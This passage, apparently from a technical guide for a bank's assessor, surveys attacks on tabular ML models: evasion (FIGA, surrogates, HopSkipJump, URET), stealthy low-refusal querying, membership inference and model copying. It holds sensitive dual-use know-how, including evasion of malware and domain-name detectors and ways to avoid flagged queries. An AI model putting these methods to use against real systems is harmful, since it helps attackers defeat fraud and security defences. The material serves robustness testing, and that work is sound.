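The Feature Importance Guided Attack (FIGA) changes a record once, without querying the model. The attacker ranks the features by how well they separate the two classes in a labelled dataset. The attack then moves the top $n$ towards their averages in the class the attacker wants to imitate. For example, if approved applicants earn more on average, the attack raises income. Each of these features moves by the same amount, $\varepsilon/n$ times the sum of the record's rescaled features. The attack clips any value outside the range seen in training and rounds whole-number columns back towards their original values.

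Gressel and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 94% across four phishing datasets and the Adult dataset, against models including XGBoost and random forests. They define success as the proportional fall in recall, the share of phishing pages that the model catches.

The figure comes from altered feature vectors, and the researchers allowed any feature to change, even if no real web page could match the result. They also searched for the best settings for each model, trying up to 52 values of $n$, 50 of $\varepsilon$ and five ranking methods on their main dataset, or up to 13,000 combinations. An attacker who couldn't query the target wouldn't know which combination to use.

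Some of the winning settings were also extreme. The best attack on XGBoost changed 20 of the 52 features, each by a fifth of the sum of the record's rescaled features. If that sum is 5 or more, the attack pushes all 20 to their minimum or maximum.

The researchers then built real phishing pages by adding invisible elements to the code, so they could change only eight features. The average success rate fell to 13.05%. (Their introduction gives 52%, but the results for the six models average about 13%.) Logistic regression was the hardest model to fool with real pages, at 1.36%, although it had been the easiest with altered vectors, where a 100% success rate required the smallest $\varepsilon$. The researchers deliberately limited their changes, removing nothing from the pages and leaving the web address alone, so a determined attacker could probably do better than 13%.

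FIGA takes only seconds, so it is still a reasonable first try.

### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker who can make only a few queries can instead attack a surrogate model, using gradients regardless of how the target works. Success then depends on whether inputs made to fool the surrogate also fool the target, which is called transfer.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, argued that inputs altered to fool one type of model can also fool other types. They trained a neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour model on handwritten digits, then tested each on images altered to fool the others. The decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the images made for logistic regression. It was the most vulnerable overall, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of images depending on which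 model they were made for. The neural network was the least vulnerable, at 0.82% to 38.27%.

They then attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to label training data for a logistic regression surrogate. The altered images fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time.

These rates are less impressive than they seem, because most of the attacks could change every pixel by up to a quarter of its range, which would be easy to see. Digits are also an easy case for transfer, because every model reads the same pixels. The images made for the decision tree had much smaller changes than the rest, so the low rates for tree surrogates don't show that trees make bad surrogates.

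Surrogates did less well in later comparisons on images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a surrogate with the same design as the target, and its altered digits fooled the target at most 40.6% of the time, while ZOO succeeded every time. When the attack had to make the target predict a particular wrong digit, the surrogate's best rate was 26.74%. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, reports that such targeted examples rarely transfer. This doesn't matter for a yes-or-no decision like the bank's, because there is only one possible wrong answer.

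The best evidence so far for trees and tables comes from Djilani and colleagues, and it is mixed. One transferred attack on XGBoost matched a direct attack on credit records, but another fell well short on intensive-care data. It therefore makes sense to train surrogates from two or three model families, attack each one under the validity rules, and run all the records on the real model. If none of the records succeeds, the surrogates may simply be poor copies.

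### What a query costs

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries to bring its altered photographs within a fixed distance of the originals. At three applications a year, our applicant would need 584 years to make that many. An automated tester could make them in a minute on a service that allows 1,800 requests a minute, the limit Chen, Jordan and Wainwright give for Google's image service.

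Some queries also cost more than others. A photo site ignores an ordinary upload, but may suspend an account that posts pictures its filter flags as offensive. Debenedetti and colleagues write the total cost as

$$Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of one that gets the answer the attacker wants to avoid. About 54% of HopSkipJump's queries fell into the second group. For the Boundary Attack it was 84% of 4,555.

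An attacker can sometimes get fewer refusals by making more queries. In the single-threshold example, suppose that each refusal brings the applicant closer to a fraud investigation. Finding the threshold to within 0.01 by binary search takes five queries, of which the bank refuses two. She could instead raise the ratio from 0.2 in steps of 0.01 until the first refusal, at 0.46, which takes 26 queries. The slower search is better for her if avoiding one refusal is worth making 21 extra queries.

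Debenedetti and colleagues build this idea into existing attacks. For one attack that limits the largest change to any pixel, it cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but raised unflagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. Their stealthiest version of HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and raised unflagged queries by a factor of 350 to 1,400. Only steps that measure a distance can be made stealthy this way, and HopSkipJump uses most of its queries for single checks of random changes. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts both kinds of step to how much worse a flagged query is for the attacker than an unflagged one, and claims to outperform the earlier stealthy attacks.

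The bank's tester should record total queries and refusals separately for each attack. The bank can then work out how difficult each attack would be for different attackers and how much it would gain from investigating repeated refusals.

### Matching the method to the access

The table is a starting point for choosing a method. Every method still needs the validity rules, and the tester should run any record the method finds through the full pipeline.

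| What the tester can use | Model and input | Method to try first | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Smooth model, numeric input | Projected gradient descent | Categories need repair after each step |
| The whole model | Tree ensemble | Search over leaves, exact if the model is small | Rules that link columns need extra work |
| Scores | Smooth model, numeric input | ZOO | Two queries per column for each gradient |
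| Scores | Tree ensemble, numeric input | Evolutionary search, or ZOO with several wider steps | ZOO's default step usually returns zero |
| Scores | Any model, categories or text | Evolutionary search over permitted edits | Can take thousands of queries |
| Labels only | Any model, numeric input | HopSkipJump from several approved records | Can stop far from the smallest change |
| Labels only | Any model, categories or varying length | Evolutionary search starting from an approved object | Refusals give no guidance |
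| Few queries, plus labelled data | Any model | Surrogates from several families | Failure to transfer proves little |
| No queries, plus class averages and a feature ranking | Any model, tabular input | FIGA | Real objects may not allow the changes |

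## One toolkit applied to mortgage records, domain names and program files

URET, the Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit, lets a tester reuse the same search code on different kinds of data, supplying only the edits permitted for each kind. Eykholt and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023. They claim it works on any type of input, and tried it on mortgage applications, domain names and program files.

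### How URET searches

URET treats an attack as a walk through a graph. Each node is a possible input, and each edge is a permitted change from one input to another. In an example from Eykholt and colleagues, edges lead from the domain name lfjx.com to lajx.com, lfjz.com and lkfjx.com. The attack starts at the unaltered input and follows edges until the model gets an input wrong or the attack uses up its budget. The full graph of domain names has about $6 \times 10^{98}$ nodes, so URET generates only the neighbours of the nodes it visits.

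The tester lists the permitted edits in a configuration file. URET comes with edits for numbers, yes-or-no values, categories and strings. The tester can also set limits on individual values and supply functions that restore the links between columns. For the loan record, such a function could set annual income to twelve times monthly income after every edit, so the attack would not waste queries on records where the two don't match.

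URET can score a node in two ways. One score is the model's error, $L(F(z), y)$, where $y$ is the model's answer for the original input. The other score is for projecting a feature-level attack back onto objects. Given the target vector $f$ that such an attack has found, URET looks for an object $z$ that raises

$$-D(\varphi(z), f),$$

where $\varphi$ is feature extraction and $D$ is a distance. This second score needs the feature extraction code but not the model's scores. If the target comes from a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump, the tester can therefore use URET on a model that returns only labels.

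URET has four ways to rank the edges leading out of a node:

- Random ranking picks edits without scoring them.
- Brute-force ranking makes every possible edit and scores each result. It is usually the slowest method and the most accurate.
- A lookup table stores the average effect of each edit on a set of training inputs. URET then ranks edits by those averages, whatever the current input looks like.
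- A learned ranker is a neural network that predicts which edits will help, either at once or after further edits. Trial and error rarely finds a successful sequence among so many edits, so Eykholt and colleagues began by training it partly on ready-made sequences.

The toolkit uses two search methods. Beam search keeps the best few inputs after each round (the number it keeps is the width) and stops after a set number of edits (the depth). Simulated annealing makes random series of edits until it reaches its time limit. Early on, it often keeps results that score worse, which helps it escape dead ends, but later it keeps mostly improvements.

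### A beam search by hand

Suppose a gradient-boosted model gives our applicant a score of −0.4. She can change three entries on her form without becoming any likelier to repay: her job title, the stated purpose of the loan, and whether she applies online or in a branch. One of the model's trees favours home-improvement loans requested in a branch, which gives these scores:

| Entries changed | Score |
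|---|---|
| None | −0.40 |
| Job title | −0.20 |
| Purpose | −0.30 |
| Branch | −0.45 |
| Job title and purpose | −0.10 |
| Job title and branch | −0.25 |
| Purpose and branch | 0.10 |

The model currently refuses the application, so a higher score means a larger error. A beam search with brute-force ranking, width 2 and depth 2 tries the three single edits, keeps the best two (job title and purpose), and extends both. Combining the new job title with another edit gives a score of −0.10 or −0.25. Combining the new purpose with the branch edit gives 0.10, and the bank approves.

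With a width of 1, the search would have kept only the job title, finished at −0.10 and reported a failure. A lookup table might also have missed the successful pair, because applying in a branch lowers the score when it is the only change.

### Proving that an attack is the cheapest

The graph formulation is older than URET. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) gave each edge a weight and scored an attack by the total weight of the edges along its path. They used A\*, a standard search method, to find the lowest-weight path that fools the model.

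A\* always extends the partial attack with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated cost still to come. If the estimate is never too high, the first successful attack to reach the front of the queue is the cheapest one in the graph. Kulynych and colleagues get a safe estimate by ignoring the rules about valid edits and calculating the distance to the decision boundary. An attacker who must obey the rules can't do better than one who may ignore them. For a linear model with score $s$ and weights $w$, the estimate is

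$$h(x) = \frac{|s(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert_*}.$$

The norm in the denominator depends on how the tester measures cost. If cost is the sum of the changes to all the numbers, the denominator is the largest weight. For the two-feature loan model, that gives 0.2/3, or 0.067, so no series of edits with a smaller total cost can get the applicant approved. The proof requires the cost of each edge to be a distance under the same norm.

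For a tree ensemble, a tester could use Chen and colleagues' lower bound as the estimate in A\* search. But each bound took several seconds to compute on large models, and A\* needs one at every node it reaches.

Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on a logistic regression that detects automated Twitter accounts. Each edit moved a number, such as the count of replies, into the next of 20 bands, or changed whether the account used a particular app. Across the 41 test accounts that the model had flagged, the smallest successful attack took 2.2 edits on average. The usual norm-based measure ignores which values an account can have. It estimated the required change to be up to 26 times smaller, which made the model look easier to attack than it was.

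A\* examined up to 32 times fewer nodes than a search with no estimate. Hill climbing, which keeps only the best node and doesn't guarantee an optimal attack, still found one for every account when the goal was only to change the decision. This is encouraging for URET, whose beam search is a wider form of hill climbing and also lacks that guarantee. But the Twitter model was linear, so one edit had little influence on the value of another. In the loan example, hill climbing fails because two edits work only when made together.

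Kulynych and colleagues also priced the edits in dollars. In 2018, an attacker could buy a tweet or reply for about $2 and a like or retweet for about 2.5 cents. When the attacker could only increase those four counts, an attack existed for 70% of the accounts, and the cheapest attack for each cost $35.70 on average.

The target in a second study was a model that watches encrypted traffic to identify which websites a person is visiting. The only edit allowed was inserting a dummy packet, and the search used the model's scores without looking inside it. Hill climbing hid the website in all 577 recordings, adding an average of 12 packets to recordings that averaged 1,750. Without a safe estimate, there was no proof that 12 was the minimum.

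This earlier framework seems less limited than Eykholt and colleagues argue. They say it handles only numeric and yes-or-no features, because norms measure distance between categories poorly, but the Twitter study encoded the list of apps as yes-or-no values and searched over it without trouble. URET's clearer advantages are its ready-made edits, choice of searches and support for more than two classes.

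### Mortgage applications

The mortgage study used 2018 data that US lenders filed under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Eykholt and colleagues received five trained models and a cleaned version of the data with 13 features. They let URET change seven of these: age, gender, race, type of credit score, underwriter, loan limit and loan duration. They attacked 1,000 approved and 1,000 rejected applications, using the model's error as the score. Beam search had a width of 5 and could make up to two changes, while simulated annealing had a time limit of one second and could make up to three. The table gives success rates in percent.

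| Model (accuracy before attack) | Random | Brute force | Lookup table | Learned ranker | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (91%) | 38 | 92 | 89 | 81 | 97 |
| Gradient boosting (95%) | 14 | 58 | 26 | 52 | 57 |
| Logistic regression (69%) | 34 | 100 | 69 | 88 | 100 |
| Random forest (81%) | 27 | 100 | 70 | 86 | 75 |
| Neural network (83%) | 36 | 100 | 94 | 71 | 97 |

Gradient boosting was the most accurate model and the hardest to fool, but brute-force ranking still changed its decision on 58% of applications, about four times the rate for random edits. Eykholt and colleagues say the learned ranker succeeds more often than the lookup table, but this was true for only three of the five models. The lookup table may have been less effective because it averages over approved and rejected applications, which need opposite edits.

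The 58% is a lower limit. A tester could easily have found the exact figure by trying every possible change to one or two columns of each application. Going by the number of categories in each column, there are 207 of these per application, made up of 22 single changes and 185 pairs. Beam search becomes useful when there are too many combinations to try, as there are with domain names.

These success rates are a poor guide to what a mortgage applicant could achieve. She can't change her age or race, and the lender probably chooses the underwriter and the type of credit score. That leaves the loan's duration and limit, which have two categories each, so she has three alternatives. All three change the loan itself, so a different decision might be correct. The success rates also count changes from approval to rejection, which no applicant wants.

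A successful attack shows that the decision depends on at least one of the columns that changed. If only race changed, that is a serious finding about discrimination, whether the decision went from denial to approval or the reverse. A bank could use URET to test for this by allowing edits to race alone and counting the decisions that change. The test would miss a model that ignores the race column but relies on something closely related to race, such as a postcode.

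### Domain names

Some malware generates long lists of domain names and tries them until one connects to its operator's server. The target was the small neural network from the adversarial training experiment on domain names. It detects such generated names and was 93% accurate. Eykholt and colleagues attacked 1,000 generated names and 1,000 ordinary ones. URET could add, delete or replace up to three characters in each name, but could not change the ending, such as ".com".

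Two tests used the search, one with the model's error as the score and the other with targets from projected gradient descent. In a third test, URET altered 13 of the 20 features directly. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Ranking or search | Name edited, guided by error | Name edited, guided by target | Features edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23 | 27 | 6 |
| Brute force | 85 | 56 | 65 |
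| Lookup table | 45 | 50 | 42 |
| Learned ranker | 70 | 43 | Not tested |
| Simulated annealing | 62 | 26 | 52 |

With a target, brute-force ranking took 22.8 seconds per name, up from 0.36 without one. The learned ranker took only 0.6 seconds but succeeded less often. With a target, simulated annealing did no better than random ranking.

The comparison between 85% and 56% isn't quite a fair test of the target-guided method. In the target-guided test, Eykholt and colleagues also stopped any feature from changing by more than 30% of its maximum, to imitate the small changes made in image attacks. The attack on features had a similar limit. These limits, rather than the method, could explain some of the lower success rates.

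The validity rules were also lenient. An edited name is useful to an attacker only if the malware can generate it and nobody else has registered it. For ordinary names, the correct label after an edit is unclear. A real company's address with three altered characters is no longer that company's address, so labelling it suspicious may be reasonable.

### Program files

The third target was a malware detector trained on EMBER, a public collection of feature vectors from 1.1 million program files. The detector was 97% accurate on test data. URET had no edits for program files, so Eykholt and colleagues wrote six kinds based on earlier work. These edits change how a file is packaged and described but are meant to preserve its behaviour.

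The researchers used HopSkipJump to find a target vector for each file, then searched for edits that moved the file's features towards it. The learned ranker chose the edits. It was trained on 12 harmless files because malware is risky to handle. With at most three edits per file, URET got 38 of 93 malicious files (41%) past the detector. The researchers report only this configuration and give no result for random edits, so it is hard to tell how much the search contributed.

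They then submitted the 38 altered files to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 60 antivirus products. The average detection rate was 82% for the original files and 58% for the altered ones. The effect varied widely between scanners. One still caught 91% of the altered files, while another's detection rate fell from 100% to 56%. Some of these products look for known signatures, which almost any edit might disturb, so not all of the drop is evidence about machine learning models.

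### How general the toolkit is

Eykholt and colleagues say the changes needed between tasks are mostly small edits to a configuration file. Their studies support this for ordinary columns and strings but not for program files.

| Study | What URET already had | What the testers added | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Edits for categories | A choice of seven columns | Five |
| Domain names | Edits for strings | Code to protect the ending; feature extraction | One |
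| Program files | The search | Six kinds of file edit; feature extraction from EMBER's makers | One |

The search code worked on all three kinds of data, which is evidence that it generalizes. But only the mortgage study compared types of model, so the other two can't show whether, for example, a tree ensemble that reads domain names would resist attack. All seven models gave yes-or-no answers. None of the studies involved sound, time series or graphs, where rules about valid changes are harder to write.

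The validity of URET's inputs depends on the rules the tester sets. Eykholt and colleagues write that its outputs will be correct according to the user's definitions. If the tester omits the rule that homeowners pay no rent, URET will search through homeowners with rent histories, as any other attack would.

Outsiders can repeat only part of the work. The public release includes the mortgage study and the edits for program files, but it leaves out the learned ranker, the malware samples, and the data and model for domain names. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that rerunning the mortgage study's attacks takes about six hours.

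URET's developers don't say how long the file edits took to write. Compiler testing, which also depends on edits that produce usable programs, gives some idea of the effort. *Mut4All* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites one tool that needed over 8,000 lines of code for 13 kinds of edit. The bank's tester would have much less to do, because URET already handles amounts and categories. Most of the work would be finding out which entries an applicant can change and how the columns depend on one another.

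### Having language models write the edits

Wang and colleagues automated the writing of edits for compiler tests. One language-model agent reads a report of a past compiler bug and proposes an edit, another writes the code, and a third runs it on sample programs and repairs any errors. From 1,000 bug reports, the system produced 722 working edits for two programming languages. Model fees were about 8 cents per edit, excluding the one-time cost of fine-tuning the model on edits written by people. An earlier system needed more than two weeks of manual repairs for 68 edits.

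With a larger set of bug reports, the edits exposed 100 compiler bugs, and developers confirmed 61 as previously unknown.

However, compiler testing restricts edits less than evasion testing does. A compiler should never crash, whatever program it receives, so an edit may change what the program does. For example, one generated edit replaces a single value with a pair of values. In an evasion test, the altered object must keep its correct label, and the checks in *Mut4All* don't test for anything similar.

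A language model can also make the edit itself. Testers traditionally had to write complex transformation scripts for each domain, according to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of tests that compare a system's outputs on related inputs. The survey describes a tool called LLMORPH that uses ordinary functions for simple edits, such as typing errors, and a language model to rewrite text in another style or dialect. This saves programming, but the tester has to check every rewrite because language models often lose the original meaning, as they did with the false claims in Cen and colleagues' experiments.

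### Having language models write the rules

Proposing rules for tables is a more promising task, because software can test a proposed rule on past records. Studies also often omit these rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that only 33 of 53 studies considered which features an attacker can change.

In *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025), a language model describes a table's columns and then writes rules from the description, such as a check of state codes against a reference list. Wide tables don't fit into the model's input, so the system splits them into batches and could miss a rule that links columns in different batches.

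In *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026) gave three language models records that contained errors and asked for rules that would catch them. All three models were small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. The rules had an average F1 score of 0.66 out of a maximum of 1. This score combines the share of flagged values that are wrong with the share of wrong values that the rules flag. Rules for unwanted extra text in a field scored 0.87, while rules for contradictions between columns scored 0.4. The twelve-times rule for income is of the second kind.

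Naming the type of error and the column in the prompt raised the models' F1 score by 0.33. Many rules failed to run. Glock and colleagues say that 87% to 100% were executable when the prompt described the rule format in full, but their table includes rates as low as 58% under that condition. Filters removed rules that failed to run, missed the error they were written for or duplicated others.

Glock and colleagues' method could suit an assessor who already has some failed attacks. If a record shows a homeowner with a rent history, a person can spot the error and name the columns at fault. The language model could then draft a rule before the next attack. However, they tested the method on data-entry errors, not on records produced by an attack.

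Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, let the language model revise its rules. They give the model descriptions of the columns, summary statistics and 100 sample rows, and it writes each proposed rule in a form that software can run. The software then tests the rule on the whole table. If more than 0.5% of the relevant rows break the rule, the software sends up to 20 of those rows back to the model, which can try up to three times to correct the rule.

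They compared this system with a single request to the same model, using hidden records to test whether the rules caught violations. For rules about which categories can occur together, recall, the share of violations caught, rose from 0.442 to 0.974 with GPT-5.6 Luna and to 0.963 with Claude Sonnet 5. For equations, recall was at least 0.919 with a single request and at least 0.996 with the full system. Recall was lower for inequalities, at 0.833 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.919 for Claude Sonnet 5.

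The full system also made many more calls to the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of checking. A separate test on news data gives some evidence that checking helps, because the average number of rules that passed fell from 46 to 19 when Zhao and colleagues stopped sending back the offending rows.

With the 0.5% tolerance, a single mistyped salary no longer stops the twelve-times rule from being mined from the data. But a rule forbidding homeowners under 23 could still pass if the bank's records contain none. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can fit the data and still be wrong. They also supplied good descriptions of every column, which many real tables lack. The bank would have to authorise sending customers' records to an outside model.

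The order in which software repairs a record can affect whether the result still breaks any rules, which is relevant to URET's functions for linked columns. In tests on basketball statistics, repairing equations before inequalities left no violations in any of 36 runs, while the reverse order left violations in 24. A tester who uses several such functions should recheck every rule after the last repair.

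A table of past applications also lacks some of the rules that an evasion test needs. Zhao and colleagues' rules apply to one record at a time, so they can't require that the number of earlier applications only rise. The records also don't show that an applicant can choose her job title but can't remove a default from her credit file. A language model might infer this from the column names, but none of these studies tested whether it can, so a loan officer should check those rules before the attack runs.

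## Testing for data poisoning, model copying and privacy leaks

Besides evasion, the bank's assessor has to test for privacy leaks, model copying and poisoning. Membership inference, an attempt to find out whether a record was in the training data, is easier to apply to new kinds of model than evasion is. The tester submits records unchanged, so the test needs no list of permitted edits or validity check. Model copying partly transfers to new kinds of model. Poisoning is the hardest of the three to test, because the tester has to retrain the model every time.

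### Finding out who was in the training data

Models tend to give more confident answers on their training records than on new ones. A simple attack therefore calls a record a member of the training data if the model gives its true outcome a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. *art.attacks.inference.membership_inference*, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) reference for these attacks, includes a cruder rule that calls a record a member whenever the model's prediction is correct. For models that return only labels, ART can measure how far HopSkipJump has to move a record before its label changes, and it treats the record as a member if that distance is large. Unlike the first two attacks, this one alters records, so it has the same trouble with categories as HopSkipJump itself.

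Choosing a threshold requires records known to be members or non-members, which an outsider doesn't have. The attacker can instead train several "shadow models" of the same type as the target on similar data, and so know exactly which records each one learned from. The attacker then trains another model to tell members from non-members by the shadow models' outputs, and applies it to the target. According to the tutorial *Attacks against Machine Learning Privacy (Part 2)* (2021), the training data for shadow models can be a noisy version of similar real data, or synthetic records made from statistics or with the help of the target model. ART can also make synthetic records, but by default it fills every column with random values between 0 and 1, which is wrong for one-hot columns. The bank's own tester can skip the shadow models, because ART's learned attack also accepts known members and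 non-members.

All these methods treat every record alike, although some outcomes are easy to predict whether or not the record was in the training data. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced, corrects for this. The tester trains some shadow models with the record in question and some without it, and notes the probability $p$ that each gives to the true outcome. LiRA converts these probabilities to

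$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which gives roughly bell-shaped distributions. It then compares how likely the target's value is under each one.

Suppose an unusual applicant repaid her loan, and the bank's model gives that outcome a probability of 0.95, so $\phi$ is 2.94. For her record, $\phi$ averages 1.0 across shadow models trained without it and 3.0 across those trained with it, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both groups. The observed value is about 19 times as likely if her record was in the training data. A version of LiRA that needs less computation uses only the models trained without her record. These would produce a value of 2.94 or more about 0.75% of the time, so the attack classifies her as a member at an accepted false positive rate of 1%, but not at 0.1%.

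The bank's model gives a very ordinary applicant 0.98, which is 3.89 on this scale. Models trained without his record average 3.8, so the result is no evidence that he was in the training data. A plain threshold on confidence would have ranked him as the more likely member.

### ART's test on a random forest

With version 1.4 of ART, IBM Research published a membership inference test on a random forest trained on the Adult data from the US census. It also tried two defences, anonymisation and differential privacy. Anonymisation groups similar records and gives everyone in a group the same values, so that each record matches at least $k-1$ others. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, and a smaller $\epsilon$ means more noise. The table gives percentages. Precision is the share of records the attack labelled as members that were members,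 and recall is the share of members that the attack found.

| Defence | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 83 | 58 | 56 | 78 |
| Anonymisation, $k=50$ | 85 | 83 | 51 | 51 | 33 |
| Anonymisation, $k=100$ | 85 | 81 | 50 | 50 | 76 |
| Differential privacy, $\epsilon=10$ | 82 | 81 | 53 | 52 | 95 |
| Differential privacy, $\epsilon=1$ | 80 | 79 | 50 | 52 | 13 |

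Guessing would score 50%, so both defences nearly stopped this attack, and anonymisation with $k=50$ did so without lowering test accuracy. But the attack was weak even without a defence. ART's crude rule would have labelled 98% of members and 83% of non-members as members, for an average accuracy of 57.5%, and the learned attack did almost no better. If the test used equal numbers of members and non-members, which fits the figures, the learned attack also wrongly labelled about 61% of non-members as members. That is too unreliable to identify a particular person as a member, and stopping such a weak attack is little evidence that a defence would stop LiRA.

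### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should report the true positive rate, the share of members found, at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. Suppose an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members correctly names 12 members and wrongly names one non-member. Its average accuracy is 50.55%, which looks harmless, but 12 of the 13 people it names are members, so it exposes them with little doubt. Most earlier attacks did poorly when Carlini and colleagues measured them this way, and LiRA found ten times as many members as those attacks at low false positive rates.

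The mistake is easy to make with ART's tools. Its example notebook, *Applying privacy metrics to ML models*, runs attacks on a random forest and a decision tree and prints only accuracies. ART's reference doesn't list LiRA, but ART's learned attack can return probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, so a tester can sort the records by probability and calculate the better measure.

Measuring an attack's success at low false positive rates takes many records, though. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, ran LiRA with 100 shadow models on decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, using six mostly medical datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, only 451 of about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings gave a true positive rate significantly better than guessing. At 0.1%, 97 did. Significance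 tests at the 5% level could produce that many by chance.

This doesn't show that the models were safe. One dataset had only 583 patients, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allowed no false positives, and only a very good attack could have reached significance. Preen and Smith also compared the records LiRA rated most likely to be members with those it rated least likely. The share of real members almost always differed significantly between the two groups, so most of the models leaked some information about membership.

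Risk rose with the gap between training and test accuracy and had little to do with test accuracy alone. Deep trees, many trees and small leaves were the main warning signs. Simple rules based on these settings, learned from one dataset, identified the riskiest fifth of settings on the other datasets with 91–95% accuracy. Calling every setting low-risk would be 80% accurate. Avoiding the risky settings usually reduced the model's performance only slightly. For random forests on one dataset, it lowered the best achievable area under the curve (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by 0.005 for the model and 0.13 for the attack.

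Preen and Smith also checked the trained models directly, for example by looking for leaves that held too few people. Models that failed all these checks were nearly always vulnerable to LiRA, but many that passed were vulnerable too. The bank could therefore use the checks to reject a model early, but not to show that one is safe.

ART also includes an attribute inference attack, which tries to work out a missing value, such as a salary, for someone known to be in the training data. A tester should also run the attack on people outside the training data. If it guesses their salaries equally well, it is using a general pattern the model learned rather than leaked individual records.

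### Copying a linear model or a single tree

Tramèr and colleagues worked out two exact ways to copy a model from its answers in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), and tested their attacks on services run by BigML and Amazon. For a logistic regression, the attacker solves equations. If the service returns a probability $p$, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b,$$

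and each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and constant $b$. The two-feature loan model has three unknowns, which is why three scores were enough to extract it.

The model that scores the nine-column loan record has ten unknowns, but real applications can't separate all of them, because annual income always moves with monthly income and the three home columns add up to 1. Eight well-chosen applications therefore reveal everything the attacker can learn, which is enough to reproduce the score of every valid record. The attacker would still need applicants with different numbers of defaults, since nobody can edit a credit file.

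To copy a decision tree, the attacker traces the boundaries of each leaf. As *BarkBeetle* (2025) summarises the method, the attacker submits a random input, notes which leaf it reaches, and finds every condition it must meet to stay there. Suppose an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 reaches leaf A. A binary search finds the leaf's lower boundary at 0.45, taking about nine queries to locate it to within 0.001. The attacker then searches in the other direction and does the same for every other feature. Querying just past each boundary reveals a new leaf, and the attacker repeats the process until no unexplored leaves remain.

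The method needs something in the model's answer that identifies the leaf, such as an unusual confidence score. With labels alone, two neighbouring leaves that both give "refuse" look the same. The method also doesn't work on random forests, as *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) points out, because a forest's combined output doesn't identify a leaf in any one tree. That study presents an attack that can copy forests as well, but it needs counterfactuals, which are explanations that give the nearest input with a different decision.

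Some attacks get the missing information from the hardware. *TrEEStealer* (2026) uses side effects of the computation inside a protected area of the processor. It copied all but one of the tested trees more accurately than the 2016 method did. An assessor needs to consider such attacks only if the threat model includes someone with that kind of access to the bank's machines.

### Copying other tabular models

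Any model that answers queries can be copied by training a substitute on its answers, although the copy is only approximate. The ready-made attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) apply to fewer models. According to the ART reference, the functionally equivalent extraction attack accepts any classifier but requires the number of neurons, which a decision tree doesn't have.

*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent measurements of model copying on non-neural models. The attacker has a few records of the right kind, knows the type of model and receives class probabilities. Before the attack, he finds the quartiles of each numeric column in his own data. He then queries the model with varied mixtures of known records. Next, he takes pairs that got different answers and repeatedly halves the gap between them to find the boundary. Finally, he changes one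 column at a time to values near a quartile. To make the copy, he trains a model of the same type on all the answers.

The table gives its fidelity, the percentage of unseen records on which the copy and the target agree, with a limit of 1,000 queries.

| Target | Adult (3 numeric columns, 8 categorical) | Crop (7 numeric) | Nursery (8 categorical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.4 | 91.6 | 97.9 |
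| Naive Bayes | 89.9 | 75.4 | 80.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.7 | 63.1 | 71.0 |
| Decision tree | 71.2 | 89.9 | 88.7 |
| Random forest | 87.5 | 91.3 | 88.7 |

The Adult column is less impressive than it looks, because about three quarters of the people in that dataset earn 50,000 dollars or less. A copy that always predicted low income would agree with a good model about three quarters of the time, and the copied decision tree did no better. The crop results are more convincing because the target models had 17 possible outputs, one for each crop.

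The method is designed for numeric columns and did worse than an older attack on average when every column was categorical. With only 100 queries, it could also do worse on numeric data, because it can use up to 55 of them for exploration. The study didn't include gradient boosting, so the random forest results are the closest guide for the bank.

Magara and colleagues also tested whether explanations help an attacker copy a model. Many services report which features mattered most to a decision. Using SHAP, a common explanation method, to choose which features to change made no difference on average compared with choosing at random. Another method, LIME, also returns the edges of the interval that each value falls in, and using these raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points. But LIME's default edges are quartiles of the data used to produce the explanations, and an attacker who calculated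 them from their own data did about as well. Withholding the edges would therefore give the bank little protection against an attacker with similar records.

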